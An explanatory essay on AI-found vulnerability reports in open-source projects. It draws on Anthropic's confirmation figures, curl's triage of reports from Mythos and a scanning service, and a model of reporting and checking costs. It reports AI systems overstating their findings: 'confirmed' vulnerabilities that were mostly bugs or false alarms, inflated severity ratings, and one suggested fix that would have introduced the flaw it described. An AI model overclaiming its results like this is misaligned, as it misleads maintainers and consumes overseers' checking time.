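Anthropic publishes a confirmation rate for the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of these findings and judged 94.2% real. That share includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms agreed with the model less often about severity. In figures from May, they confirmed as real 90.6% of the findings that the model had rated high or critical, but Anthropic reported that only 62.4% deserved either rating.

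VulnCheck, a security company, doubts Anthropic's confirmation rate because the public list of findings contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weak evidence of false alarms, since a duplicate can still be a real flaw. But it suggests many confirmed findings gave maintainers nothing new to fix.

Curl's experience shows that a reviewer can be right about a problem but wrong about its importance. In its first report on curl, Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already described.

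In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the project 45 more reports of vulnerabilities, each with a test case. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

So 91% of the reports described a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's own confirmation rate, but only 11% described a vulnerability, as they had claimed to. Curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure. A test case can prove that a program misbehaves under certain conditions, but not that anyone would ever create those conditions. Many of the AI-written reports that curl receives depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

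The fix suggested in the completely wrong report would have replaced safe code with code that had the vulnerability described in the report.

### The cost of writing and the cost of checking

Mozilla observes that it is cheap to ask a model for a "problem" in some code, but slow and expensive to respond to the answer. A simple model shows why this matters. Let p be the chance that a report is right, w the cost of writing it, r the reward for a correct one, c the cost of checking it and v the value of learning about a real flaw. Then

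sending a report pays if p > w/r

checking a report pays if p > c/v

Suppose the reward for a valid report is $500, roughly what curl used to pay for a minor vulnerability. A report that takes $300 worth of work to write is worth sending only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. If AI reduces the cost to $5, a 1% chance is enough. A maintainer who spends $200 worth of time checking each report, and values a real one at $2,000, benefits only from reports with more than a 10% chance of being right. Reporters therefore gain, on average, by sending reports with a 1% to 10% chance of being right, even though the maintainer loses by checking them.

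A company that runs its own AI reviewer can avoid this by setting a threshold for comments, as OpenAI does with the formula for its code reviewer. A public project can't set a threshold for strangers, but it can change their incentives. Curl stopped paying for reports, which lowered r. It also considered charging a fee for each report, which would have raised w, but decided that this would create extra work and deter some people with genuine findings. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but this did little to deter anyone who could open a new account.

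Lowering c can work better, especially if a machine does the checking. In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that AI slop had not been a problem in code changes proposed to curl, because about 200 automated checks ran on each one before a maintainer spent any time on it. A required test case can do the same for vulnerability reports. Google has moved this way in its other bounty programmes. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes the company as preferring concise reports with only a test case and whatever else it needs to confirm the bug.

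However, Google began requiring stronger proof for some open-source reports in March 2026 but still had to suspend that programme in October. Such a rule saves little time if people have to read each report to see whether it complies.

Volume is a problem even when the success rate is high. In 2025, curl reported that each report took at least 1.5 hours of people's time, so ten reports in a day would take at least 15 hours to check. Better reports can take longer. In his slides from October 2026, Stenberg put the work at hours to days per issue, mostly spent understanding the problem and deciding whether it is a vulnerability. Anthropic has the same difficulty on a larger scale. By November, its models had produced 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities, about six times as many as the outside firms had reviewed, and it says human review limits how many it can report.

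Even when most criticisms are right, an overseer can trust them in bulk only if it can check them as fast as they arrive. Two weeks after the 45 reports reached curl, eleven of the bugs they described were still unfixed. Stenberg was glad to learn about the flaws, but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings continued to be so trivial.
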